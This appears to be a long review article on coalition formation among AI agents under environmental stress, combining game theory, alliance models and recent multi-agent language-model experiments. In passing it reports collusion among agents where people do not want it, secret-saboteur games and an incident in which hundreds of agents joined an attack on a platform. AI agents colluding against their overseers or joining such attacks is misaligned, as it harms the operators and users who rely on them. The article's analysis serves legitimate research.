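# How clusters of AI agents merge, split and change alliances under environmental stress

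## Clusters, coalitions and environmental stress

AI agents are systems that choose actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal. When they work side by side, they can form groups that merge, split or exchange members. Economists developed the mathematics of such groups for people and firms, and computer scientists now apply it to robots and to agents that run on language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Much of the interest in these groups comes from what can go wrong. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish three problems: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict between agents with different goals; and collusion, where agents cooperate in settings where people do not want them to, such as markets. A change in a group's membership can turn one of these problems into another. One possible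 cause of such a change is environmental stress, a change in conditions that lowers what agents can obtain or makes cooperation harder.

### Six agents on one budget

In a hypothetical example, six agents, A to F, test software on a shared computing budget. The operator allots 90 hours of processor time a day, 15 to each agent. One full test run takes 25 hours and earns one unit of credit, which the agents that pooled their hours divide equally. No agent has enough hours for a run alone, but two together do, so they work in pairs, AB, CD and EF, and each agent earns half a unit a day.

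The operator then cuts the budget to 60 hours, 10 per agent. Each pair now holds 20 hours, which is too few to finish a run. AB and CD pool their 40 hours and complete one run, which gives each of the four agents a quarter of a unit. This is a merger, in which two or more groups become one. E and F earn nothing until D leaves the group of four and joins them. ABC and DEF now hold 30 hours each, each group finishes a run, and every agent earns a third of a unit. D's move is a realignment, in which agents leave one group for another while both groups continue.

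ABCD would probably have split (divided into two or more groups) if the operator had restored the 90 hours while the four agents still worked together. Four agents with 60 hours complete two runs, the same number as two separate pairs, but the larger group uses more resources on messages.

At every stage the six agents form a partition, meaning that each agent belongs to exactly one group. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) defends this assumption by arguing that rate limits, compute budgets and the limited amount of text a model can take in at once stop an agent from serving several coalitions during one task. The assumption fits the budget case, where an hour spent on one run can't be used for another, but it fits less well when an agent is only reading two message boards.

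Partitions multiply quickly. Three agents have five: all together, all apart, and three ways of leaving one agent out of a pair. To count them for $n+1$ agents, pick one agent and suppose that $k$ of the other $n$ are outside its group. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose those outsiders and $B_k$ ways to divide them up, so

$$B_{n+1}=\sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom{n}{k}B_k,\qquad B_0=1.$$

Four agents can be partitioned into groups in 15 ways, six in 203, ten in 115,975, and twenty in about 52 trillion. A program can compare all 203 partitions of six agents, but with twenty it can only check small changes, such as one agent moving. The partition into ABC and DEF passes that check because an agent that switched groups would share one run among four, and an agent alone would finish nothing. Game theorists call such a partition Nash-stable. The number of partitions also matters when interpreting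 data, because a search through the 115,975 possible groupings of ten agents will very often find one that looks meaningful.

### Acting alike and acting together

A cluster is any set of agents grouped by some measure, whether or not they cooperate. The choice of measure can determine the result. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that 25 models, each sampled 50 times, often gave near-identical answers to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, metaphors about time supposedly fell into two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, ran three clustering methods on 2,150 answers that the original team had shared with them. One method found at least 42 clusters, another 5 and the third 4. They did find similarity in their own sample of 750 answers from 15 models, where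 80.5% compared time to a river. But 20% to 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas also passed the original study's threshold for similarity, simply because they answered the same prompt. Researchers therefore need a baseline for similarity before they try to explain a cluster.

Agents often act alike simply because they run on the same model. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the loop in the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents share a group chat and pursue common goals. At the start of a session, an agent receives a prompt with its identity, tools, current goal, recent chat and memory file. It reasons, takes a single action, such as a click or a message, and repeats. After 40 actions, it decides what to add to its memory. The agent runs on a language model, which turns the text it receives into probabilities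 for what to write next. Copies of one model have the same parameters, so when they receive the same prompt, they draw from the same distribution and will often do the same thing without any agreement.

That is correlated behaviour: agents act alike because they share a model, prompt or information, without influencing one another. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured it on 2.51 million answers to estimation questions, which 15 open-weight models gave before any communication. They divided each error into a part that all copies of a model share on that question and a remainder peculiar to the single answer. The shared part made up a median 0.906 of the variance. With that correlation $\rho$, a team of $N$ copies is worth

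$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent answers, which for thirty copies comes to 1.10. The remainders of teammates were uncorrelated, so nothing had passed between the agents. They were wrong together because they were the same model facing the same question.

Mixing models helps only to a limited extent, since answers from different models in the same data still correlated at 0.591. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a mean correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Those models are older, but there is little reason to expect better models to diverge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture.

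The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* recounts a case from John Searle in which people scattered about a park run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. A dance troupe could make exactly the same movements as part of a performance. Searle located the difference in the dancers' shared intention. With AI agents, an experimenter can take a more practical approach and interfere with one of them. If someone in the park is held back, the rest still run for the shelter, but if a dancer is held back, the others adjust if they are really dancing together.

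Coordination means that agents adjust their actions to one another, through messages or observation. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. They gave four agents a short arithmetic task each and a shared store for notes, but no prompt mentioned that anyone else used the store. Two of the tasks were halves of one problem. In one run, an agent could work out that its half was 34 but needed its partner's 39 to reach the answer, 1,326. Both agents wrote down their halves, checked the store again, found the missing number and submitted the right product. In two independently built versions of the experiment, joint success occurred in 49 and 47 of 50 runs. It never occurred in either version when each agent had a private store and nothing else changed, so the agents were relying on the shared store and not merely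 thinking alike.

In the same run, the other two agents had both saved a result under the same name. One of them read the other's number, judged it incorrect and submitted its own. A log of who read what would show this as contact, even though it didn't change the answer.

Matching choices can also be mistaken for coordination. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) had models choose among options without communicating, and counted matching choices as success. People manage this through focal points, which are options that stand out to everyone. The models beat human participants most clearly when they were told only to pick an answer, with no mention of a partner, and models from the same family matched even more often. Despite the paper's title, this is correlated behaviour in the sense used here, because no model's choice affected another's.

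Agents can also coordinate by behaving differently from one another. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), ten agents proposed numbers whose sum had to match a hidden target, and were told only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react identically, they overshoot together, so they need complementary roles. Riedl compared the real guesses with time-shifted versions, which preserve each agent's habits but remove any coordination between them. Prompting agents to think about what the others might do made the groups more differentiated and better aligned. However, on one main test only about 3.5% of single experiments passed at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce, so the claim rests on pooled results. Success rates also did not differ significantly between the prompts.

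A coalition is a cluster whose members coordinate for a joint benefit and treat each other differently from outsiders. A faction is a coalition that opposes another part of the same population. The trio ABC qualifies as a coalition if its members pool hours with each other and refuse them to E. The evidence would be stronger if A gave up hours it could have used itself to cover C's shortfall, but declined to do the same for E.

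An agent's favouritism towards its group is more informative when the agent gives something up for it, as *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) found. Chen put agents into arbitrarily named groups and had them divide ten points between a member and an outsider. When the agent could keep nothing for itself, the group label alone gave members of GPT-4.1-mini's group an advantage of 6.23 points. When the agent could keep points, the advantage shrank to 1.84. Watching groups favour their own for ten rounds then added 3.77 points. Under scripted histories of equal treatment, favouritism fell to about zero on all fifteen OpenAI models in the study. A label alone is therefore poor evidence of a coalition, and even when an agent gives up points to favour its group, it may be imitating what it has observed. The size of the effect also depends on the prompt's wording, since rewriting the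 prompt in plain prose removed the effect of history on GPT-4.1-mini.

### Four kinds of stress

Scarcity pulled the pairs together in the budget case because a run required a fixed number of hours, more than any pair had. A further cut, to 30 hours, leaves each agent with 5. Five agents then have just enough for one run between them, and the sixth would only take a share of the credit. Each of the five earns a fifth of a unit without the sixth agent and a sixth of a unit with it. Scarcity has therefore produced the largest group so far and also a reason to expel a member. If every hour had earned its own small credit, with no fixed requirement for a run, the agents would have gained nothing by pooling.

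An outside threat, such as an attacker or a rival group, makes a larger group more useful when members can share the defence. It can also split a group if the rival rewards defectors or if members start to suspect each other. Kozobarich reports a small example of such suspicion in the AI Village, although the threat there came from inside. In a game with secret saboteurs, one agent mistook GPT-5's badly indented code for a hidden message, and the group voted GPT-5 out. There is less direct evidence on outside threats. Chen cites earlier reports of threat-driven hostility between agents but objects that such experiments did not separate the effect of a group's label from that of its history.

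When communication takes more resources, small groups usually have an advantage because they have fewer channels to maintain. Four agents that all talk to one another maintain six channels, while two separate pairs maintain two in total. Coordination can also fail while the channel still works. When Abrahamsson and colleagues deleted one sentence telling agents to check their workspace again before submitting, the number of GPT-6 Astra runs in which any agent read another's entry fell from 50 out of 50 to 1 out of 50. Yet copies of one model may keep making the same choices after they lose contact, so a group can look united from outside after its members have stopped coordinating.

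The effect of losing members depends on what they contributed. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) distinguish redundant information, which several parts hold, from synergistic information, which is available only from the parts together. Redundancy is robust, while synergy is efficient but can collapse when a single element fails. Clones can add only redundancy, so a team of identical copies should be able to lose members with little disruption, whereas a team of specialists that loses one may have to recruit, merge or dissolve. A team may also face these choices simply because it has too few members left. For example, if C disappears from ABC, the remaining 20 hours are no longer enough for a run.

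The claim that stress makes groups merge is therefore too vague to test. A testable claim would specify the kind of stress and what the group gains by staying together. It would also have to account for agents reacting separately to the same stress. Agents facing the same shortage may change course at the same moment without being allied, just as the people in Searle's park each run for shelter when it rains. To help tell the two apart, researchers can compare the agents under stress with the same agents without stress, and with the same agents under stress but unable to influence one another.

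### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical models, such as the six-agent case, show what follows from stated preferences and payoffs, but they cannot show that real agents have those preferences. Alliances are easy to score in games with fixed rules because the payoffs are known and betrayals are visible, but the rules may have made alliance the obvious move.

Controlled experiments are the best source on causes because the experimenter can change one condition and hold the others constant, but they need many runs. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared configurations that ought to perform equally and found that differences of up to about 15 percentage points were compatible with its pooled data. That is larger than many of the gains reported for new ways of organising agents. Replication matters for the same reason. In the second version of the shared-store experiment,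 the overall pattern recurred, but one model's rate was 28 points lower.

In simulated worlds, groups can develop over long periods and under several pressures at once, but this makes it hard to isolate any one cause. Kozobarich describes the AI Village as closer to a field site than a controlled experiment. According to a review that Chen cites, 90% of studies of language-model societies break at least one principle of valid design.

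Incident reports can establish that something happened outside a planned test of group behaviour, as with the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which roughly 700 agents took part. They lack a comparison case in which the same agents could not communicate, so their causal claims depend on logs and on experiments that recreate part of the situation.

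## Game theory of joining, merging and splitting

No single agent gains by leaving ABC or DEF, but five of the agents could earn more by forming a group. On the 60-hour budget, the five would have 50 hours, enough for two runs, so each would earn two-fifths of a unit instead of the third it earns in a trio. The sixth agent would earn nothing. Therefore, whether ABC and DEF last depends on which moves the agents can make and whether a group can refuse or expel a member.

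### The value of a group and the core

Game theorists write $v(S)$ for the value of a coalition $S$, the total that its members can secure together. They use "coalition" for any set of agents, even one that never forms. In the budget case, $v$ is the number of completed runs, which is 0 for one or two agents, 1 for three or four, and 2 for five or six. This value is superadditive, which *Stable partitions in coalitional games* defines to mean that two separate groups never produce more than they would together. The agents still have to divide the total, so superadditivity alone does not imply that everyone should merge.

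A group blocks a proposed division if it could give all of its own members more by acting alone. The core is the set of divisions that no group can block. If $x_i$ is agent $i$'s share and $N$ is the set of all agents, a division in the core satisfies

$$\sum_{i\in N}x_i=v(N)\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_{i\in S}x_i\ge v(S)\ \text{ for every group } S.$$

The core of the budget case is empty if the agents can divide credit however they like. Any five of them can earn 2 units, which is all that six can earn, so the other five can gain by dropping any agent that receives a share. An agent with nothing can also undercut the others. Suppose A to E take 0.4 each and F has nothing. F can offer to replace E for 0.2, which leaves A to D with 0.45 each. E can then make a similar offer, and the bidding can continue indefinitely.

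A fixed rule of equal shares stops the bidding and makes the case a hedonic game, in which each agent ranks the groups it could belong to and cares about nothing else. Here every agent ranks a group of five first, groups of three and six equal second, and a group of four below those. In such a game, a partition can be stable in several senses:

- It is Nash-stable if no agent would rather join another group or be alone, whether or not the other group wants it.
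- It is individually stable if no agent can move to a group it prefers without making a member of that group worse off.
- It is core-stable if no set of agents would all prefer to leave their present groups and form one of their own.

| Partition of the six agents | Nash-stable | Individually stable | Core-stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of three | Yes | Yes | No |
| Five together, one alone | No | Yes | Yes |
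| All six together | Yes | Yes | No |

A sixth agent would like to join a group of five, but its arrival would cut each member's share from two-fifths to a third. If any agent can write to the group's shared workspace, Nash stability is the relevant test, and the outsider can join. If members control access, individual stability fits better. Core stability matters when agents can arrange to leave together, which requires a way to communicate beforehand.

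### When no partition is stable

Some games have no Nash-stable partition. *A Game-Theoretical Model of the Landscape Theory* (Le Breton, Shapoval and Weber, 2020) gives an example with two players, one who wants company and one who wants to be alone. When they are apart, the first joins the second, and when they are together, the second leaves. Neither of the two possible partitions lasts, so the pair will merge and split forever even if their environment doesn't change. If the second player can refuse company, however, staying apart is both individually stable and core-stable.

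The instability arises because the two agents want different things. A Nash-stable partition always exists if any two agents put the same value on each other's company and each agent's payoff is the sum of those values over its group. Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002) proved this in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*, as Le Breton and colleagues recount. The proof adds up the values of all pairs that share a group. If an agent gains 3 by moving, its new ties are worth 3 more than its old ones, so the sum also rises by 3. The sum can't keep rising because there are finitely many partitions, and when no single move raises it, the partition is Nash-stable.

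Equal valuation is a strong assumption for agents with different skills, since a specialist may be useful to an agent that cannot help it in return. Even when the assumption holds, a Nash-stable partition may break down if players can move together. In another example from Le Breton and colleagues, players 1 and 2 are worth 1,000 to each other and share a bloc with player 3, who lowers each of their payoffs by 100. Player 4 is alone and would lower them by only 50. Neither player 1 nor player 2 will leave the other to join player 4, but each gains 50 if they move together.

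### The merge-and-split procedure

These definitions describe where agents might come to rest, and leave open how they get there. Apt and Witzel (2007), in *A Generic Approach to Coalition Formation*, study a procedure with only two kinds of move. In its most common form it works as follows:

1. Start from any partition of the agents.
2. Pick two or more groups and compare what each member earns now with what it would earn in the combined group. Merge the groups if no member would lose and at least one would gain.
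3. Pick a group and a way of dividing it, apply the same test to its members, and split the group if the division passes.
4. Repeat until no merger or split passes the test.

Every permitted step makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. Agents outside the groups involved are unaffected because their own groups don't change. Total payoff therefore rises at each step, so no partition can occur twice. Since the number of partitions is finite, the procedure must stop.

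The requirement that nobody loses matters because, as Apt and Witzel show, majority approval does not give a consistent ranking. Suppose three different partitions give three agents payoffs of (2, 3, 0), (1, 2, 2) and (3, 1, 1). Two agents prefer the first to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. If a majority could impose a change, the agents might cycle through the partitions indefinitely.

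Apt and Witzel prove that every sequence of mergers and splits in this procedure ends at the same partition if that partition meets two conditions. First, any two non-overlapping subsets of the same group must do better together than apart. Second, any set of agents drawn from more than one group must do worse together than divided along the existing group lines. Many games have no such partition, and the result can then depend on the starting point and the order of moves.

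Engineers use merge-and-split because agents can run it without a central planner. *Game Theory for Signal Processing in Networks* (2015) describes it as the most popular rule of its type in that field and lists convergence from any starting point among its advantages. *A Coalitional Game for Distributed Inference in Sensor Networks with Dependent Observations* (2015) applies it to sensors that pool their readings. *Split-Merge Dynamics for Shapley-Fair Coalition Formation* (2026) adds a fairness standard based on the Shapley value, which is an agent's average contribution over all the orders in which the members could have joined. The process stops only when every group meets that standard and no merger is strictly profitable, so a productive group can still break up if it divides its gains unfairly.

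### Sharing a shock

The following illustration is hypothetical and comes from no published source. Each agent's supply of some resource fluctuates, and an agent that faces the fluctuations alone suffers a harm of $s$, the size of the shock. Agents in a group of $k$ pool their supplies and take equal shares. If their fluctuations are independent, the variance of each share falls to $1/k$ of what it was. If harm is proportional to variance, each member then suffers only $s/k$ and so gains $s(1-1/k)$. Each member also pays $c$ to coordinate with each of the other $k-1$ members, which leaves a net benefit of

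$$u(k)=s\left(1-\frac1k\right)-c(k-1).$$

Each further member adds less protection than the one before but costs the same. The benefit peaks where $s/k^2=c$, so the preferred size is near

$$k^*=\sqrt{s/c}.$$

With $c=1$, raising $s$ from 4 to 9 to 36 increases the preferred group size from 2 to 3 to 6. If communication then becomes harder and $c$ rises to 4, the preferred size falls to 3. Environmental stress can therefore increase the preferred size by making supplies less reliable, or reduce it by making communication harder. The table gives each member's net benefit.

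| Group size | $s=4,\ c=1$ | $s=9,\ c=1$ | $s=36,\ c=1$ | $s=36,\ c=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 17 | 14 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 4 | 22 | 16 |
| 4 | 0 | 3.75 | 24 | 15 |
| 5 | −0.8 | 3.2 | 24.8 | 12.8 |
| 6 | −1.67 | 2.5 | 25 | 10 |

Suppose six agents have settled into three pairs at $s=4$, and then $s$ rises to 9. Under merge-and-split, two pairs can combine, because each of the four members would get 3.75 instead of 3.5. The third pair stays out, since a group of six would give everyone only 2.5. The group of four can't split, because any division would leave someone with 3.5 or less. The procedure therefore stops with one group of four and one group of two.

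When the agents move one at a time, each to the group that gives it the highest payoff, one agent leaves its pair for another pair and raises its payoff from 3.5 to 4. Its former partner, now alone with a payoff of 0, joins the remaining pair. This leaves two groups of 3 in which every agent gets 4, the highest payoff available at this level of stress.

All six agents would gain if one member of the group of four moved to the pair. Payoffs would rise from 3.75 to 4 for the mover and the three agents it left, and from 3.5 to 4 for each member of the pair. The merge-and-split rules prevent this because the mover would first have to split off alone, at a payoff of 0. Apt and Witzel suggest adding transfers and swaps to the permitted moves. The result can also depend on which split the agents try first. If all six had started in one group at $s=9$, the same rules could have divided them into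 3 and 3 or into 4 and 2.

Agents that can only move one at a time can also get stuck. At $s=36$ and $c=1$, all six agents do best in one group, where each gets 25. When $c$ rises to 4, each gets only 10, but would get 16 if they split into two groups of three. Merge-and-split allows that division. If agents can only move one at a time, they all stay, because an agent that leaves alone gets 0. A group may therefore hold together under stress only because its members have no way to leave together.

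Pooling also protects agents less when their shocks are correlated. If a fraction $\rho$ of the variance is common to all agents, pooling removes only the rest, and the preferred size becomes $\sqrt{s(1-\rho)/c}$. At $s=36$, $c=1$ and $\rho=0.75$, it is 3 instead of 6. Pooling offers no protection when a shortage hits everyone equally and at the same time. The equal cut in the computing budget led to mergers only because a run had a minimum size.

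### Rivals and outsiders

In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the political scientist William Riker argued that when one side's gain is the other's loss, participants form coalitions they believe are just large enough to win. Once a coalition is sure of winning, another member adds nothing and still takes a share. In a standard example, five parties hold 5, 40, 26, 25 and 4 of 100 seats. The parties with 26 and 25 seats have a majority of 51 together. If partners divide power in proportion to their seats, the party with 26 gets 51% of it in this coalition but only 39% in one with the largest party. The party with 25 gets 49% instead of 38%, so the two govern together and the largest party ends up in opposition.

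On this reasoning, a coalition should recruit members when its rival grows stronger and shed them when its rival weakens. But Riker's result assumes that players are rational, have perfect information and can pay one another for support. Eric Browne objected in 1971 that party leaders who can't rely on their own members' votes have reason to build a larger coalition than they need. The same would apply to agents that sometimes crash or lose contact, because a coalition of the smallest winning size loses as soon as one member drops out. Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1974 that some forces push winning coalitions towards the minimum size but cannot keep them there.

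A group's value can also depend on how outsiders are grouped. In *Coalition Formation*, Ray and Vohra (2013) model this with a partition function, which gives a group's value for each way of dividing up everyone else. In one of their examples, firms sell the same product. If the firms form $m$ cartels, counting a lone firm as a cartel of one, each cartel earns $K/(m+1)^2$, where $K$ depends on demand and costs. With three firms and $K=144$, each firm earns 9 if they all stay separate. If two merge, their cartel earns 16, or 8 per firm, and the outsider also earns 16. If all three merge, they earn 36, or 12 per firm.

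Two firms therefore lose by merging without the third, while the third gains. Apt and Witzel's proof that merge-and-split must stop does not cover such cases, because it relies on outsiders being unaffected. Whether a firm gains by leaving the three-firm cartel depends on what the other two do. Its profit rises from 12 to 16 if they stay together, but they would earn more by separating, 9 each instead of 8. If they separate, the firm that left also earns 9, which is less than the 12 it earned in the cartel.

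### Agents that look ahead

In *Coalition formation as a dynamic process*, Konishi and Ray (2003) model agents with this kind of foresight. Groups form and dissolve over many periods, and an agreement binds its members for one period. Agents judge a move by all the payoffs they expect to follow. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much weight an agent gives to the next period relative to the present one.

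In one of their examples, three players earn 2 each if they all stay together. Players 1 and 2 would earn 3 each as a pair. If players 2 and 3 paired up, player 2 would earn 4 and player 3 would earn 1. Every other group earns nothing. Short-sighted players 1 and 2 would break away to earn 3 each, but player 2 would then leave player 1 for player 3. A farsighted player 1 expects this and refuses to break away.

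The group of three collapses anyway. Player 2 can leave alone, earn nothing for one period, and then form the pair that pays it 4. With a discount factor of $\delta$, staying is worth $2/(1-\delta)$ and leaving is worth $4\delta/(1-\delta)$, so player 2 leaves if $\delta$ is above one half. Someone who recorded only immediate payoffs would see player 2 leave for a payoff of zero and might attribute the split to error or outside pressure.

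Konishi and Ray prove that their model always has an equilibrium when the number of possible states is finite, even in games whose core is empty. The equilibrium may involve chance, and it may be a cycle in which groups keep forming and breaking up, which they interpret as constant renegotiation. These cycles can occur without any change in the environment, so a split that follows a shock might have happened without it. The model also assumes that all the agents foresee one another's moves and hold the same beliefs about them, which is a demanding assumption for agents that have only just met.

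### Agreements without an enforcer

Most of these models assume that agents keep their agreements. Ray and Vohra state explicitly that their survey assumes the enforcement problem is solved once a coalition has formed. In the budget case, nothing forces D to hand over its hours after it joins E and F. An operator could enforce the agreement, for instance with a shared account that releases the hours automatically, but agents that form groups on their own initiative have no such device.

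The usual reply is that an agreement can enforce itself if the agents expect to meet again. Suppose a group expels any member that fails to pay what it owes. In the shock-sharing example with $s=36$ and $c=1$, a member expelled from a group of six would lose 25 in every later period. With a discount factor of one half, those losses are worth 25 today, so the agent will make any payment up to that amount.

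Expulsion is a weaker threat when members can leave together. Three of the six could form their own group and earn 22 each, so each would lose only 3 a period. If the trio can stay together, none of its members will give the other three more than 3 a period. A large group can therefore demand less of its members when small groups do well on their own.

*Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) studies whether cooperation can last when groups of players can deviate together, assuming that no player can commit to future behaviour and that players punish only when it is worthwhile for them. Under some conditions, the threat of later punishment deters groups from deviating and sustains a wide range of cooperative outcomes. In other settings, joint deviations prevent cooperation. Much depends on how cautious the deviators are. In *On Conservative Stable Standard of Behavior and Perfect Coalitional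 Equilibrium* (2026), a joint deviation counts as profitable only if every member prefers every outcome that might follow, so one bad possibility is enough to deter it.

Self-enforcement also changes the predicted effect of stress. In the shock-sharing formula, a larger $s$ always favours larger groups. *Informal Insurance, Enforcement Constraints and Group Formation* (2002) studies communities whose members insure one another without contracts. By contrast, it finds that stable groups have a maximum size, however large the community, and that greater environmental risk can reduce total insurance. This can happen, for example, when greater risk makes a small group worth sustaining, so its members no longer need the large one.

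Some evidence supports the limit on size, although it comes from people. In *Risk Sharing in Village Economies Revisited*, Bold and Broer compared a model of this type with data from rural Indian villages. The largest groups in the model that could withstand members leaving together were substantially smaller than a typical village, and the model predicted a realistic degree of insurance. If agents without an enforcer face the same constraint, a harsher environment could split a large group even though every member needs more protection.

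## Models of rival blocs and of groups that fuse and break

The agents on the computing budget can work out what any group would earn because they know the price of a test run. Researchers who study wars, markets or gangs rarely know what a group that never formed would have been worth to its members, but they may be able to judge how well each pair gets along or count the groups of each size. Landscape theory uses relations between pairs to predict who will side with whom. Fusion-fission models use simple rules for merging and breaking up to predict the number of groups of each size.

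### Sides chosen pair by pair

The political scientists Axelrod and Bennett (1993), in *A Landscape Theory of Aggregation*, asked how nations or firms divide into two opposing blocs. In their model, each actor $i$ has a size $s_i$, which measures how much it matters to the others. Each pair has a propensity $p_{ij}$, positive if the two tend to cooperate and negative if they tend to clash. The distance $d_{ij}$ is 0 if the two are in the same bloc and 1 if they are in different ones. An actor's frustration is then

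$$F_i=\sum_{j\neq i}s_j\,p_{ij}\,d_{ij}.$$

Being apart from a friend adds to an actor's frustration and being apart from an enemy reduces it. Large friends and enemies count for more than small ones. Weighting each actor's frustration by its size, and counting each pair once, gives the energy of the whole partition:

$$E=\tfrac12\sum_i s_iF_i=\sum_{i<j}s_i\,s_j\,p_{ij}\,d_{ij}.$$

Low energy means that friends are mostly together and enemies mostly apart.

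Actors switch sides one at a time, and only when the switch lowers their own frustration. A switch by actor $k$ affects only the pairs that include $k$, so the energy falls by $s_k$ times the fall in $k$'s frustration. The actors stop at a local minimum, where no single switch would lower the energy further. *Axelrod and Bennett's model of competing bimodal coalitions* identifies these minima as the model's Nash equilibria. The actors must eventually reach one if nobody who wants to switch is permanently prevented from doing so. There may be several minima, and which one the actors reach depends partly on which sides they start on.

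The argument needs symmetric propensities, $p_{ij}=p_{ji}$, the same condition as in Bogomolnaia and Jackson's proof. Without symmetry, an actor that switches can raise the energy, because the others may lose more than it gains. In *On Alliance Prediction by Energy Minimization, Neutrality and Separation of Players*, Hatamian treats symmetry as a computational convenience and concedes that it may oversimplify real players. A program can find the lowest-energy partition without symmetry, but self-interested actors may not stop there, so the calculation no longer predicts what they will do.

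### Seventeen nations and nine companies

Axelrod and Bennett tested the theory on the Second World War. They took the five major European powers and the twelve countries that had a defence or neutrality pact with any of them, and measured size with an index of population, industry and military strength. For each of the 136 pairs, they subtracted a point for ethnic conflict, another for a border dispute and another for a recent war. They added a point if the two governments were of the same type (democratic, fascist or communist) and subtracted one if the types differed. Religion could add or subtract up to a point. They weighted all five factors equally and left existing alliances out of the scores.

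Seventeen countries can divide into two blocs in 65,536 ways. With data from 1936, only two of these were local minima. The lower one put Britain, France, the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Yugoslavia, Greece and Denmark in one bloc, and Germany, Italy, Hungary, Romania, Finland, the three Baltic states, Poland and Portugal in the other. Only Poland and Portugal were misplaced, since Germany invaded Poland and Portugal stayed neutral. The second minimum put the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Greece in one bloc and the other fourteen countries in the other. Only 154 of the possible partitions contain two errors or fewer, so Axelrod and Bennett put the probability that at least one of two random guesses would do as well at 0.0047. Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because anyone who knew in 1936 which governments were fascist would also have beaten it.

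The 1939 data are more relevant to environmental stress. With these data, the model placed Poland on the correct side, which left Portugal as the only error. The propensities had hardly changed, except those affected by Romania's turn to authoritarian government. But Germany had mobilised faster than the Soviet Union, so Poland's hostility to Germany now carried more weight than its hostility to the Soviet Union. In the model, a growing threat therefore realigned Poland without changing its attitude to either neighbour. This is only one country, but it suggests how alliances could shift among agents whose preferences stay fixed.

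The second test concerned nine computer companies that joined rival alliances in 1988 to set standards for the Unix operating system. Each firm wanted a large alliance but did not want its competitors in it. Axelrod and Bennett set the propensity at 0 for distant rivals, where the two considerations cancel out, and at −1 for close ones. Two partitions tied for the lowest energy. One matched the real alliances except for IBM, which it put with Sun, AT&T and Prime instead of with their opponents. The other misplaced four of the nine firms, about as many as random assignment would.

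Axelrod and Bennett took the positions of two firms as given and calculated that randomly assigning the other seven would do as well as the more accurate partition one time in sixteen. This is weak evidence, and the theory gives no reason to prefer that partition to the one it tied with.

### Was the answer built in?

The physicist Serge Galam objected that the theory's output reduces to its input. His *Fragmentation versus Stability in Bimodal Coalitions* (1996) showed that for any partition, some set of propensities makes it the only energy minimum. A correct prediction therefore confirms that someone scored the propensities well, and the energy calculation adds little. The warning is fair, although Axelrod and Bennett scored the countries by a fixed rule from historical data, so nothing guaranteed a match. It would be circular to estimate AI agents' propensities from records of who had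 worked with whom and then "predict" the same teams.

Another objection concerns the limit of two blocs. Florian and Galam (2000), in *Optimizing Conflicts in the Formation of Strategic Alliances*, reran the wartime calculation on the same data but allowed any number of blocs. They found a single minimum with three:

- the Soviet Union and Greece
- Germany, Italy, Estonia and Latvia
- Britain, France and the other nine countries, including Poland, Hungary and Romania

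Its energy was −132.36, compared with −94.23 for Axelrod and Bennett's better partition. The close match with history therefore depended on assuming there would be two sides.

The Unix result fared worse. With the original propensities and no limit on the number of alliances, Florian and Galam found 150 minima, with an average of 6.57 alliances each. Since every propensity was zero or negative, firms had little reason to join anyone. They then varied the penalties for rivalry until some pairs had positive propensities. This produced 14 different two-alliance outcomes, but the real one ranked ninth, with a weight of 2.7%. Axelrod and his co-authors had defended the limit of two by arguing that a standard loses value as rival standards multiply. Florian and Galam replied that the firms' payoffs already rose with the size of their alliance, so the calculation should have produced a small number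 of alliances without the limit.

Hatamian defends the theory. He reproduced the original wartime result, then added a neutral camp, and Portugal moved into it by itself. When he instead let propensities weaken with distance, over a characteristic length of about 2,000 kilometres, Portugal joined the Allies. He takes this as incremental evidence that the model is robust, because two substantial changes improved its results or at least did not worsen them.

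Florian and Galam had also allowed countries to be neutral, but none chose to be. This may be because, in Hatamian's algebra, a neutral position exactly halfway between the blocs carries the average of the penalties for joining each side, and an average is never lower than both. He therefore placed the neutral camp closer than halfway to each side, which makes neutrality attractive by assumption. He defends the limit of two blocs by arguing that physical theories also take some fundamental facts as given. That is reasonable for a war already known to have had two sides, but with a population of AI agents, the number of groups is often what an observer wants to find out.

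### Structural balance and one frustrated triangle

Axelrod and Bennett also gave the example of Israel, Syria and Iraq, three countries that dislike one another. If there are only two blocs, at least two of these enemies must share one. Suppose each country has size 1 and each propensity is −1. The energy is 0 when all three are together and −2 when any one is apart from the other two. Three partitions therefore tie for the lowest energy, and Galam observes that switching between them doesn't change the energy. Physicists call such a system frustrated, using the term more strictly than Axelrod and Bennett do.

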